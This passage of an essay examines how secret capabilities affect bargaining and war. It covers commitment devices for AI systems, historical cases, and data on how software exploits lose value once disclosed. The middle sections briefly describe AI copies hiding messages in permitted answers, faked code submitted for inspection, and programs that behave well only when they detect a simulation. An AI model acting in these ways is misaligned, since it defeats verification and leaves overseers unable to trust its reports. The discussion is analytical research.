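DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general theorem about such devices, for any number of parties. It concerns outcomes that can form an equilibrium, in which no party could gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. An outcome qualifies if it meets two requirements:

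- It is feasible, meaning that some joint plan would produce it. The plan may include a random draw that everyone can see.
- Each party, knowing its own secrets but not the others', expects at least as much from the plan as it could secure if all the others joined forces to hold it down.

They also prove that an outcome failing either requirement can't be an equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and every efficient outcome that gives all parties this minimum can therefore be an equilibrium. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013), for devices that can't disclose anything, also requires that no party would gain by lying about what kind it is. That requirement excludes the agreement between A and B, because a weak B would always say that it was strong.

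Conditional rules can easily become circular. If B's rule is to disclose once A's rule commits to the agreement, and A's rule is to commit once B's rule discloses, neither rule can produce an answer before the other. The proof avoids this by having each rule check only which rules the other parties submitted, without working out what those rules would do. All parties submit their rules at the same time. If everyone submitted the expected rule, they all disclose to each other and carry out the plan. If one party submitted anything else, the others share their information among themselves, tell that party nothing and punish it. By the second requirement, the punished party does no better than it would have under the plan.

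But a rule that recognises its partners by their exact form will also punish a party whose rule is worded differently, even if that rule would have done the same thing. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that responds to how other programs behave. They built on an idea that Oesterheld (2019) had used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated copies cooperates outright and the chain ends.

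In DiGiovanni and Clifton's program, cooperating also means disclosing private information, and no program can carry out the plan until it has everyone's information. They solve this with a shared random signal that, with probability ε, makes all the copies disclose and cooperate without checking anything. This lets a cheat gain at most *u*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. When ε is 1 percent and *u* is 100, that is at most about 2 points. For a party whose strength is a secret, the unchecked disclosure is more worrying. A smaller ε reduces this risk but makes the chain of simulations longer.

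The theorem also leaves open which of the many possible agreements the parties would choose. Any agreement that gives strong B between 60 and 80, and weak B between 20 and 40, meets both requirements. A would like to submit a rule that gives B the lowest of these figures, and B would like one that gives it the highest. If both do, neither recognises the other's rule, and they punish each other by going to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this difficulty. Clifton adds that better disclosure can't solve it, although the parties could agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash.

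Some of these agreements also rely on threats that B would rather not carry out. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak. An agreement that gives B 70 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak is worth 54 to A on average, less than the 56 it could expect from the old gamble of offering 20. A accepts only because B has committed itself to fight if A refuses, even if B is weak and would do just as well by taking the 20.

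### Can anyone enforce the promise?

The theorem assumes that A can commit to not exploiting what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that their devices require.

The promise is also harder to police in the case of the software flaw than in their example. B would notice a sneak attack, but A would repair its air defences inside its own network and could pass the work off as routine maintenance. B could check by trying the flaw again, but if the flaw no longer worked, B would already have lost the strength it needed to punish A. The promise would also have to last. After a complete repair, A could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, twice the 30 that the agreement had left it, so A would be tempted to take the land back for as long as the land was worth having.

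A promise to forget would be safer for B, but human inspectors can't forget on purpose. Software may be able to do something close to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI system could send a copy of itself into a sealed computing environment they call a secure box. There the copies could read one another's complete code but couldn't act on the outside world. They would work out what each side's device would do and report only that to the originals. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other side's device withholds, the box would delete its contents. A would never learn the flaw, so it couldn't repair it and wouldn't need to forget it. Clifton likewise imagines copies that inspect one another and send back only what the parties need to reach a bargain.

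The two sides would then have to trust the box instead of each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that it needs no mediator, because the systems and their copies make all the decisions and the box only provides security. But someone has to build it, and each side would have to make sure that the other had not left a way out. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention existing techniques that might help, such as secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

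Even a perfect box has to release some information. If A's copy reports that B would win with probability 0.7, A learns that it has a serious weakness somewhere and may start to look for it. A's copy could also hide a message in a permitted answer. For example, if it may propose any division of the land to six decimal places, it could use the last few digits to indicate which program A should examine. Both sides could limit such messages by allowing only round numbers, though this would make the bargain slightly less exact.

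The hardest practical question is how one side could verify that it has received the other's true code. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that a system would have to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour, and that sharing the code could give away information the system wants to disclose only under certain conditions. They suggest building systems in separate modules, so that a system could expose the part that makes its decisions without exposing the part that stores its secrets.

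B would gain little by using a fake copy to prove its strength. If the box also contained an accurate copy of A's air defences, B's exploit would either work against them or fail, whoever had supplied it. A fake is more dangerous when it is used to make promises. A could send in a copy that honours every agreement, while the system that controls A's forces is not bound to do so. B might ask to read that system's code on the machine that runs it, but A could keep another version on a different machine and switch to it later. A genuine program could also behave well only when it detected that it was in a simulation. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this in their model by hiding from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, but a real system might find other clues.

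Even if everyone were honest, differences between developers could make disclosure difficult. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Clifton also suggests two more basic limits. A very complex party's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that an opponent could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation, and it may be hard to verify that the party has disclosed its real information at all.

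Clifton expects the greatest difficulty early on, when AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another's workings or design more transparent successors. A system that knew how to build such a successor might still delay if building it would give a rival time to get ahead. Clifton also warns that a modest improvement in the ability to make credible commitments could lead parties to commit to carrying out threats more often, which would increase the losses from conflict.

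## Secret weapons and secret plans as causes of war

Governments keep many secrets, but they face B's dilemma only when revealing their strength would reduce it. Fearon thought this was often true of war plans. An opponent who knows a state's plans is likely to do better in a war, and therefore in the bargaining before it, which would explain why states rarely publish their war plans. He called the idea plausible but noted that nobody had yet worked out the theory behind it. His example was the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904.

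### What Japan could not show Russia

Japan and Russia exchanged a series of proposals over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions. They did not want a war in Asia, which would have drawn resources away from places they cared about more. But they thought Japan would not dare to attack and would have to settle for less.

Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. If "almost certain" means 90 percent, the two sides' estimates add up to 140 percent. If the prize were worth 100 and war cost each side 10, Russia would have demanded at least 80 and Japan at least 40, so no settlement could have satisfied both.

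Much of the disagreement came from information only Japan had. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia, and its planners had designed an offensive around them. Japanese leaders also knew how much their relatively untested army had gained from a decade of reform, training and investment. Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan to Russia might have made it less likely to work.

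Only the plan and the intelligence behind it were secrecy-dependent. A well-trained army fights well even if the enemy knows about the training, and Britain, Japan's ally, already had a better idea of that army's quality than other powers did. Japan might have corrected part of Russia's mistake by letting Russian officers watch its troops on manoeuvres. The case therefore supports Fearon's claim only in part, because it is unclear how much of Russia's confidence would have survived an accurate view of the Japanese army. The chief of staff's condition that Japan attack immediately also suggests that he expected the odds to get worse, which would have been a reason for war even without any secrets. (The navy, however, asked for two more weeks to improve its odds at sea.)

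### Strength that soldiers can show

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 1,200 Union infantry under John Wilder were defending Munfordville, Kentucky. They had beaten off one Confederate attack and refused several demands to surrender when Braxton Bragg arrived with about 24,000 men. Wilder had heard claims of overwhelming strength before, so he asked to see the Confederate force for himself. Simon Buckner, one of Bragg's commanders, rode with him along the Confederate lines and let him count the guns. Wilder surrendered, and the two sides avoided a battle.

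In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) uses this story to challenge the standard account, in which strong states want to show their strength but can't. He points out that soldiers and leaders have often found easy ways to show it. At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet officers from the relief force they had just defeated. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. If such methods are available, the unraveling argument implies that hidden strength should not cause wars. Lindsey concludes that states can sometimes show their strength but choose not to, because an opponent who knows more will fight better.

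Wilder's tour did Bragg no harm because 1,200 surrounded men could do little with what they learned. A larger army with time to move might have used the same information to find a weak point in the lines.

### Fighting an opponent who has to guess

In Lindsey's model, both sides know the costs of war, the overall balance of forces, and what to expect from B's most obvious line of attack. Only B knows how good its alternative is. Suppose the obvious attack is in the north and the alternative is in the south. A can prepare its best defence in only one place, and catching A in the wrong place doubles B's chance of winning. The following percentages fit Lindsey's formulas.

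| B's attack | B's chance if A guards the north | B's chance if A guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| North, any B | 20 | 40 |
| South, strong B | 80 | 40 |
| South, middling B | 40 | 20 |
| South, weak B | 20 | 10 |

Lindsey illustrates the three kinds of B with examples from the Second World War. The United States was strong against Japan in 1945 because the atomic bomb was a better option than an invasion even if Japan knew about it. American officials considered demonstrating the bomb but decided against it, partly because Japan might then have moved American prisoners near the targets or massed fighters against the bombers. The Allies were middling before they landed in France in 1944. Their secret floating harbours let them supply an army in Normandy without capturing a port, but Normandy was the better choice only while the Germans defended Calais more heavily. The Allies were weak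 in the Mediterranean in 1943. They had no realistic alternative to invading Sicily, so they tricked the Germans into preparing for an attack on Greece.

In the model, A makes an offer. If B refuses, it can either prove everything about its alternative at no cost and settle, or go to war. In a war, the two sides choose where to attack and defend without seeing each other's choice. Suppose the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and the two sides split equally what peace saves. If B reveals its alternative, it gets a settlement equal to its percentage chance of winning against an informed A. Suppose also that an uninformed A guards each place half the time.

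| B | Chance against uninformed A | Chance against informed A | Strength lost by revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Middling | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Weak | 30 | 20 | 10 |

B's share of the saving is 10. Strong B would lose 20 by revealing itself, which is more than that share, so it fights. Middling B loses nothing by revealing itself, because A still can't tell where it will attack even after learning how good both options are, so it settles. Weak B does equally well by fighting or settling, and in equilibrium it sometimes fights.

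A then fights a mixture of strong and weak opponents. If A thinks that 4 percent of possible Bs are strong, 16 percent middling and 80 percent weak, war breaks out 12 percent of the time. Weak Bs fight one time in ten, so two thirds of these wars are against a weak opponent. Because A fights twice as many weak opponents as strong ones, it does equally well guarding either place, so it is willing to vary its defence.

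A could prevent all these wars by offering slightly more than 25. Weak B would accept, and strong B would reveal itself because it could no longer hide among weak opponents who fight. To be sure of peace, A only has to satisfy its weakest possible opponent, not its strongest as in Fearon's version of the gamble. But A can expect 73.6 from this offer and 74.8 from making no serious offer, because most weak opponents back down anyway. Lindsey suggests that this may be why wars often start without serious offers. Stalin later explained his surprise at the German attack of 1941 by saying that Hitler had made no demands beforehand.

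The model also implies that war is impossible if fighting would cause large enough losses or if A thinks a strong opponent is likely enough. War is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable, because A will make concessions to avoid a devastating surprise and B has little reason to keep a minor one secret. B's willingness to fight doesn't prove that it is strong. A may even go to war because it overestimates B, if the mistake leads A to guard against an attack that B can't make and leave a real target exposed.

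Lindsey assumes that B must reveal everything about its alternative or nothing. In this model, being strong means having a good southern option, so a strong B can't prove its strength without telling A where to expect the attack. Clifton's distinction between B's chance of winning and the secret behind it therefore does not help. It might help if B had a hundred possible targets and could prove that one was vulnerable without showing which.

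### The Gulf and Minorca

Lindsey's main example of an underestimated opponent is the United States before the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and refused to leave. Its commanders did not expect to defeat the American army, but they thought they could inflict several thousand casualties, after which Washington would negotiate. American planners expected a direct assault on Kuwait to leave 2,000 dead and 8,000 wounded, which was unacceptable under their commander's instructions. They chose instead to go through the desert around Iraq's western flank, and expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties.

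The United States could easily have proved that this "left hook" was possible. Most of the satellite navigation receivers its forces used were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought, and Iraq could have sent a few vehicles into the desert to check that armour could cross it. But the plan worked best if Iraq kept its strongest forces in Kuwait, and Iraq did keep them there, with more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches.

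This clearly explains why the United States kept its plan secret, but it is weaker evidence that the secret caused the war. If Iraq had learned of the plan and moved its forces, expected American casualties would have risen again, giving Iraq more reason to hold out. The ease of the victory also surprised both sides. The United States didn't know how weak the Iraqi army was, so it could not have disclosed this.

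Lindsey's example of an overestimated opponent is from 1756, when Britain and France were already fighting in North America but had not declared war. The British feared an invasion across the Channel. France had given up the idea by January and had no troop transports in the Channel ports, but it kept pretending to prepare. Britain brought in 8,000 Hessian troops and kept a stronger fleet at home than it needed, leaving the Mediterranean island of Minorca poorly defended. France took the island, and Britain declared war.

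Lindsey thinks a stronger British force in the Mediterranean might have prevented the war. That is possible, but fighting was already under way in America, so the mistake may explain where the war spread better than why it happened. He also found no evidence that fear of invasion made Britain more willing to offer concessions, so the French bluff seems to have influenced British deployments but not the bargaining.

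Secret plans of this kind are common in war. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, in which nearly three quarters of the surprises concerned the direction or place of the attack. But a survey of surprise attacks can't show how often a secret prevented a settlement.

### Arming in secret

Unlike Fearon and Lindsey, who begin with a state that already has a secret, *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) begins with two states that have none. Each state decides how much to spend on its military, then the two bargain, and they go to war if the bargaining fails. The paper shows that, across a large class of such models, states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

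A simple example from Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Investing in Failure* helps explain why. Two countries dispute a prize, and each secretly decides whether to arm. An institution then proposes an equal split, and if either country refuses, they fight. Suppose the prize is worth 100, arming costs 15, and war gives each country the following amounts, not counting the cost of arming.

| Country | Against an unarmed rival | Against an armed rival |
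|---|---|---|
| Armed | 70 | 20 |
| Unarmed | 40 | 10 |

An unarmed country accepts the offer of 50, but an armed one refuses because it would get more by fighting an unarmed rival. If both countries had a policy of never arming, either could do better by secretly arming and fighting, which would bring it 70 − 15 = 55 instead of 50. If both always armed, each would get 20 − 15 = 5, and either could do better by not arming, which would bring it 10. So if both follow the same policy, it has to be an unpredictable one. With these numbers, each arms half the time and expects 30 whether it arms or not. They avoid war only when neither has armed, which happens a quarter of the time, although both would prefer a guaranteed 50.

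A rival can exploit a predictable country. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) give a related reason why hidden weapons can't guarantee peace. If both sides were sure that their weapons would prevent a war, each would spend the money on something else, since the other side would not notice.

In these models, countries hide how heavily they have armed. Their weapons do not lose their value when revealed, so inspections could in principle remove the uncertainty. Lindsey notes that a peaceful outcome becomes possible when Meirowitz and Sartori let countries reveal their forces perfectly.

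Better information can still make war more likely. Meirowitz and colleagues find that direct peace talks reduce the chance of war once a dispute has begun, but this makes arming less risky and so encourages it. If arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the extra arming raises the overall chance of war. A mediator who hears each side in private can avoid this, partly by sometimes keeping a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would lead to more arming or less.

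Suspicion of hidden arming can also cause a war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) shows that if rivals can see a military build-up perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters it. If a build-up might go unnoticed, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence of one, and the state it attacks may have no secret weapon.

### The drone raid of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country and launched from lorries parked nearby. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day.

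Secrecy about the drones can't have started the war, which was already more than three years old, but Lindsey's argument also applies during a war. Both sides may learn about their overall strength from battles, but each new method of attack gives one side something new to hide. Ukraine could have disclosed the drones before the talks at any of three levels of detail.

| Disclosure | What Ukraine could have said | What Russia could have done |
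|---|---|---|
| Existence | It has a new way to attack the bombers | Move the aircraft and strengthen the guard |
| Effect | It can hit several distant bases on the same day | Look for launch sites inside Russia as well |
| Method | It has hidden drones in lorries near the bases | Search lorries, arrest the drivers and stop the attack |

If Russia had ignored a vague warning, Ukraine would have lost little but gained nothing in the talks. If Russia had believed it, it would have had a reason to protect the bombers, and it could have done so without knowing how the drones worked. In this respect the raid was more like an ambush than a software flaw, because much of its value depended on the target staying where it was. Proof that Ukraine could hit the bombers would have made the warning more convincing, but it would also have left Russia with fewer possible methods to consider, since few weapons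 could reach such distant bases from Ukraine.

The raid revealed at once that the capability existed, what it could do and most of how it worked. Afterwards Russia could check lorries and build shelters, although it could not be sure whether Ukraine had other drones in place. Ukraine's gain did not depend on continued secrecy, because the bombers were already destroyed and Russia no longer builds those types. If Ukraine had shown the drones to Russian negotiators instead, Russia could have removed the threat without losing an aircraft.

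A credible warning probably would not have changed the result in Istanbul, where the two sides agreed to exchange prisoners and return bodies but not to stop fighting. They were far apart on territory and Ukraine's future security. Losing some bombers would reduce Russia's ability to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities but would do little to change who held the disputed land. Ukraine also had a strong military reason to keep the plan secret.

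### Would the secret have changed the offer?

*Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, an International Security podcast episode on Green and Long's research, raises the concern that if neither side can show what it can really do, both may become too optimistic about a war, and deterrence may fail. But a secret can cause a war in this way only if the other side would have offered enough to prevent the war had it known. If A already thinks that B is probably strong, it offers 60 even without knowing about the flaw in its own air defences, so the secret does not cause a war. If the two sides are fighting because neither trusts the other to keep an agreement, revealing the flaw would not solve that problem.

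An opponent can also allow for secrets that it can't identify. Fearon points out that leaders should distrust their own estimates, because they don't know what the other side knows. Suppose A has learned from experience that one in five opponents who seem to have a 0.3 chance of winning actually has a 0.7 chance because of a hidden advantage. A can then estimate such an opponent's chance of winning as 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, which is correct on average.

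This corrects A's beliefs but does not prevent the war. A strong B would refuse an offer based on the average, so A still does best by offering 20 and ends up at war with the one opponent in five that has the secret.

Smaller secrets are easier to allow for. If the hidden advantage raised B's chance of winning only from 0.30 to 0.35, the least B would accept would rise from 20 to 25. Offering 25 would leave A with 75 for certain, while offering 20 would leave it with 80 if B had no secret but an expected 55 from a war if B had one. The higher offer is better for A if more than one in five opponents has such a secret. A can therefore avoid war by offering more when secrets are small and common, but may still risk war when they are large and rare.

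Real governments may be less careful than A is. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, argues that states often fail both to gather information about their opponents and to disclose information about themselves. A government that has not looked for hidden capabilities in past opponents has little basis for estimating how common they are.

Finding a secret in the history of a war is also weak evidence that the secret caused it. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that uncertainty must be compatible with both peace and war, since otherwise the parties could predict the outcome from the uncertainty itself. Governments probably have military secrets in most serious disputes, including those they settle peacefully. A fair test would compare disputes in which one side had an important secret with similar disputes in which neither did, and count how many in each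 group ended in war. The wars of 1756, 1904 and 1991 can't provide this comparison, because Fearon and Lindsey chose them as examples of disputes that ended in fighting.

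## How much a software exploit loses once it is disclosed

Software flaws are better documented than war plans. Companies record when someone reports a flaw and when they fix it, and security firms record when attackers first use it. Researchers can use these dates to test the assumption in the example of A and B that B's exploit stops working soon after A sees the flaw. Many scholars assume the same about real exploits. In *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, Healey (2023) quotes one version of this claim, that showing off a cyber capability is counterproductive because revealing it can leave it "inert". Healey, who has worked on cyber issues in the White House, thinks this is badly exaggerated.

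### From disclosure to repair

A revealed exploit stops working only if the target learns that its software has a flaw, identifies the flaw, gets a patch to correct it, and installs the patch on the machines that matter.

If A learns only that some flaw exists, it may be able to protect itself without finding the flaw. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) points out that the owner of a dam could respond to a threat against its flood gates by disconnecting them from the internet. An air defence network is harder to disconnect because its radars have to share what they detect.

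An owner can also hear about a flaw without understanding how serious it is. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined 207 exploits that belonged to a private group of researchers with government customers. Six used flaws that outsiders had publicly described, apparently without anyone recognising them as security problems. The public entry for another flaw listed it as a way to make a system unavailable, while the group was using it to gain greater control of the system.

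In the example, A repairs its own software. Most real owners have to wait for the software's maker to write a patch, and the maker may have stopped supporting the product. Thirteen of the 207 exploits worked on unsupported products, which were unlikely ever to be patched. A patch may also cover only one of several products that share the same code. Ablon and Bogart mention a flaw that Microsoft fixed in its own product but that remained undiscovered in another company's.

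When the maker does write a patch, it normally gives it to every customer. If B shows a flaw to A, B may therefore lose the ability to use it against C and D as well. The earlier comparison of B's lost strength with its share of the saving left out this loss. Repairing one flaw may also stop a whole attack from working, because some exploits combine several flaws. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four in Microsoft software.

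Installing the fix is usually the slowest step. Healey's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that affected billions of devices. Developers needed two weeks to produce fixes. Nearly a year later, about a quarter or more of downloads of the software were still of vulnerable versions, and one American federal agency reported spending more than 33,000 hours on the problem. Healey also cites research by the company Kenna Security, which found that one to two weeks after a patch appears, defenders usually start repairing systems faster than attackers try to exploit them. After another six or seven months, attacks again outpace repairs because some organisations still haven't installed the patch.

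### How long the secret would have lasted

How much B loses by revealing a flaw also depends on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret. If somebody else is about to find and report it, B loses little by showing it to A.

The exploits Ablon and Bogart studied date from 2002 to 2016. Analysts searched public records to see whether an outsider had since disclosed each flaw. Using the 127 exploits with enough information, they estimated that a flaw stays out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group finds it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model of how much longer they would last.

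The 6.9-year average measures the time until a flaw becomes public, not how long an exploit keeps working afterwards. An exploit can also stop working while the flaw is still secret. In 21 of the 207 cases, programmers had removed the flaw while revising the code, without anyone reporting it as a security problem. The average leaves those cases out, so it probably overstates how long a secret exploit stays useful against up-to-date software.

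Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders find and disclose flaws that someone is keeping secret. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the public records of software projects to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered, and got a much higher figure.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207 exploits from one private group | 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
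| Period | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the group's secret flaw public | Two parties independently report the same flaw |
| Rate | 5.76 percent in a typical year | 12.7 percent overall, from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android |

An earlier version of the second study put the rate even higher, at 15 to 20 percent according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates after finding that some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automatic testing software.

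Much of the remaining difference comes from the kinds of flaws in the two samples. The private group picked flaws that it could turn into working exploits, often in Microsoft products whose source code is not public. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to open-source projects, including some that an attacker might not be able to exploit. Many researchers search that code, often with the same tools and for the same rewards. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. But Herr and colleagues' method misses some rediscoveries, because it could count a second report only if it arrived before the patch became public, and hardly anyone reports a flaw after that.

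The studies also differ less than their headline rates suggest. Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life of an exploit by assuming that the risk of discovery is the same every year. Under that assumption, an average of 6.9 years means that outsiders find about 13.5 percent of the flaws each year, which is more than twice 5.76 percent and close to the rates for Chrome and Firefox. The two RAND figures differ partly because the 5.76 percent rate comes from a larger group of exploits, including some whose status was uncertain and some that had disappeared in code revisions, and partly because it is a median across years that varied widely. A government that relied on the 5.76 percent figure could easily overestimate how long its exploits would stay secret.

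People in the exploit trade were also sceptical. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that a government mainly wants to know how often its adversaries secretly find the same flaws, which neither study could measure. Both studies are now out of date, because their data end before AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers.

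### After a flaw becomes public

Attackers often become interested in a flaw when it is published. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, covers 495 flaws whose first evidence of attack appeared in the first half of 2026, and compares the date of that evidence with the date each flaw entered the public catalogue.

| First evidence of an attack | Share of the 495 flaws |
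|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23 percent |
| 1 to 31 days after | 15 percent |
| 32 to 365 days after | 32 percent |
| More than a year after | 30 percent |

The median delay fell to 80 days from 120 days in 2025, which gives owners less time to install a patch. The drop doesn't mean that more of these attacks relied on secret flaws, because the share of flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from about 29 percent. American guidance now recommends patching within three days in the most dangerous cases, but according to Tenable (2026), a security company that contributed data to Verizon's annual report on breaches, the gap between disclosure and repair is widening.

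These figures count only flaws that attackers are known to have used. New entries on VulnCheck's list equalled 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in the same six months, so most published flaws may never be useful in attacks. A third of the entries were in software for managing websites, which is weak evidence about how quickly a defence ministry would repair its radars. But the figures show that publication does not generally make a flaw harmless.

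The best-known example is EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), the agency considered the flaw so dangerous that it debated telling Microsoft, but it kept using the exploit. It warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit.

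| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By mid-2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue in secret |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft after learning of the theft |
| March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes the exploit |
| May 2017 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, spreads through unpatched machines |
| 27 June 2017 | Another destructive program, NotPetya, uses the same flaw |
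| 2019 | More than a million machines are still vulnerable |

Microsoft had already repaired the flaw when the exploit appeared online, as Fortune (2017) reported the next day. The American government had also run what an official called an "aggressive awareness campaign" to get companies to install the patch, according to Fortune. WannaCry still hit machines in more than 150 countries, including hospital machines. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* faults the NSA for not making clear to the public how dangerous the flaw could be. Blake Darché, a former NSA network analyst quoted by CyberScoop, expected spies and criminals to keep using EternalBlue for years. Healey reports that the most frequently detected ransomware of 2019 used it.

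EternalBlue therefore remained dangerous long after its disclosure, but it no longer gave the NSA much advantage. From March 2017 the agency could not rely on it against a careful target, and from April anyone could copy it and attack American hospitals and companies that had not installed the patch. The British had similarly feared that Germany would copy Window and use it against them. Copying EternalBlue did far more harm because the exploit took little effort to reuse and many machines were vulnerable.

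### Showing an exploit to make a threat

These records are relevant to a dispute about whether a state can use an exploit as a threat. Martin Libicki, an early scholar of cyber conflict, wrote in 2013 that threatening a target with a specific capability makes that capability harder to use, because the target will put more effort into finding the flaw or working around it. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay similarly argue that most cyber operations depend on deception, and that a target will close the openings once the deception fails.

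Healey replies that a revealed exploit loses its power gradually, and that a crisis may be over before the target has finished its repairs. He cites a study of 5.2 million attempted attacks, 66 percent of which used flaws at least five years old. Even well-defended organisations can take time to remove an intruder. Three months after the discovery of Sunburst, a Russian espionage campaign that reached American federal networks in 2020, the American government could say only that it had "largely" removed the Russians.

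Healey concedes that a revealed capability is most likely to be lost when the target is narrow, such as a single government department. B's target is narrow because it needs to disable A's air defences, and vulnerable computers elsewhere are no use to it. Suppose B's chance of winning depends on the share of A's systems that the exploit can still disable, rising steadily from 0.3 if A has repaired them all to 0.7 if it has repaired none. If the two sides split the saving equally, B gains by revealing the flaw only if its chance stays above 0.6, which requires more than three quarters of A's systems to remain vulnerable. If only a quarter did, roughly the share of downloads of the logging software that were still vulnerable after a year, B's chance would be 0.4, and it would have done better to keep the secret and fight.

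A threat against a whole society is different, because an exploit that still works on a quarter of the machines in A's ordinary businesses may be enough for B to frighten A. Healey notes that the most damaging incidents have generally hit many targets at once, which will tempt states to use this kind of threat.

Timing also limits what B can obtain. B might reveal the flaw on Monday and win a concession on Tuesday, while most of the radars are still vulnerable. But if A finishes its repairs a month later, it can threaten to take the concession back. Brandishing an exploit should therefore work better for demands that A can meet at once and can't easily reverse, such as releasing a prisoner, than for a lasting division of land.

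Healey also describes how a hidden cyber capability could mislead a stronger power. If nobody had discovered Sunburst before the crisis over Ukraine in early 2022, the United States would have underestimated Russia's position. Russia could have restarted all the infected computers just after a speech by President Putin warning the Americans to back down. The threat would have been hard to dismiss as a bluff, though Healey thinks this might have backfired, given how strongly America and Europe turned out to support Ukraine.

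A state can avoid losing an exploit by making only a general threat. President Biden told Putin that the United States had "significant cyber capability" and said publicly that Putin did not know exactly what it was. Russia could not fix any vulnerability based on that statement. It also had little reason to change its estimate of American strength unless it already had evidence from elsewhere.

### Burning one exploit to suggest others

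Neuman and Poznansky propose a middle option between boasting vaguely and revealing every exploit. A state with many exploits privately sends its opponent its demands and the details of one zero-day in the opponent's systems. The sender has "burned" that exploit, because the opponent can now repair the flaw, but it can still threaten to use the exploits it has kept.

They argue that such a message suggests how sophisticated the sender's remaining arsenal is and shows that the sender cares enough to give up something valuable. The value of the exploit it chose also indicates how much is at stake. Because the message is private, the opponent can give in without public embarrassment. It may also take the warning as a sign of good faith, since the sender has demonstrated its capability without causing damage.

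Burning an exploit proves that the sender had it. Neuman and Poznansky think the target can be reasonably sure that the sender's remaining exploits are at least as damaging, but this assumes that the sender has more. A strong sender with ten exploits would burn the least valuable one, and if that exploit is only as good as a weak sender's only exploit, the target sees the same signal from both.

The value lost by burning an exploit may not keep a weak B from imitating a strong one. Suppose A agrees to give B 70 if it believes B is strong, but makes a final offer of 20 if B stays silent. A strong B would refuse the 20 and could expect 60 from a war, so convincing A is worth 10 to it. A weak B would accept the 20, so convincing A is worth 50 to it. The loss alone would separate the two only if a strong B lost less than 10 by burning an exploit and a weak B lost more than 50.

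Real prices make this unlikely for ordinary software. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. The group they studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, though finding the flaw usually takes longer. They also cite a report that the FBI paid about $1 million for the technique it used to unlock an iPhone, a trivial sum for a state in a dispute over territory.

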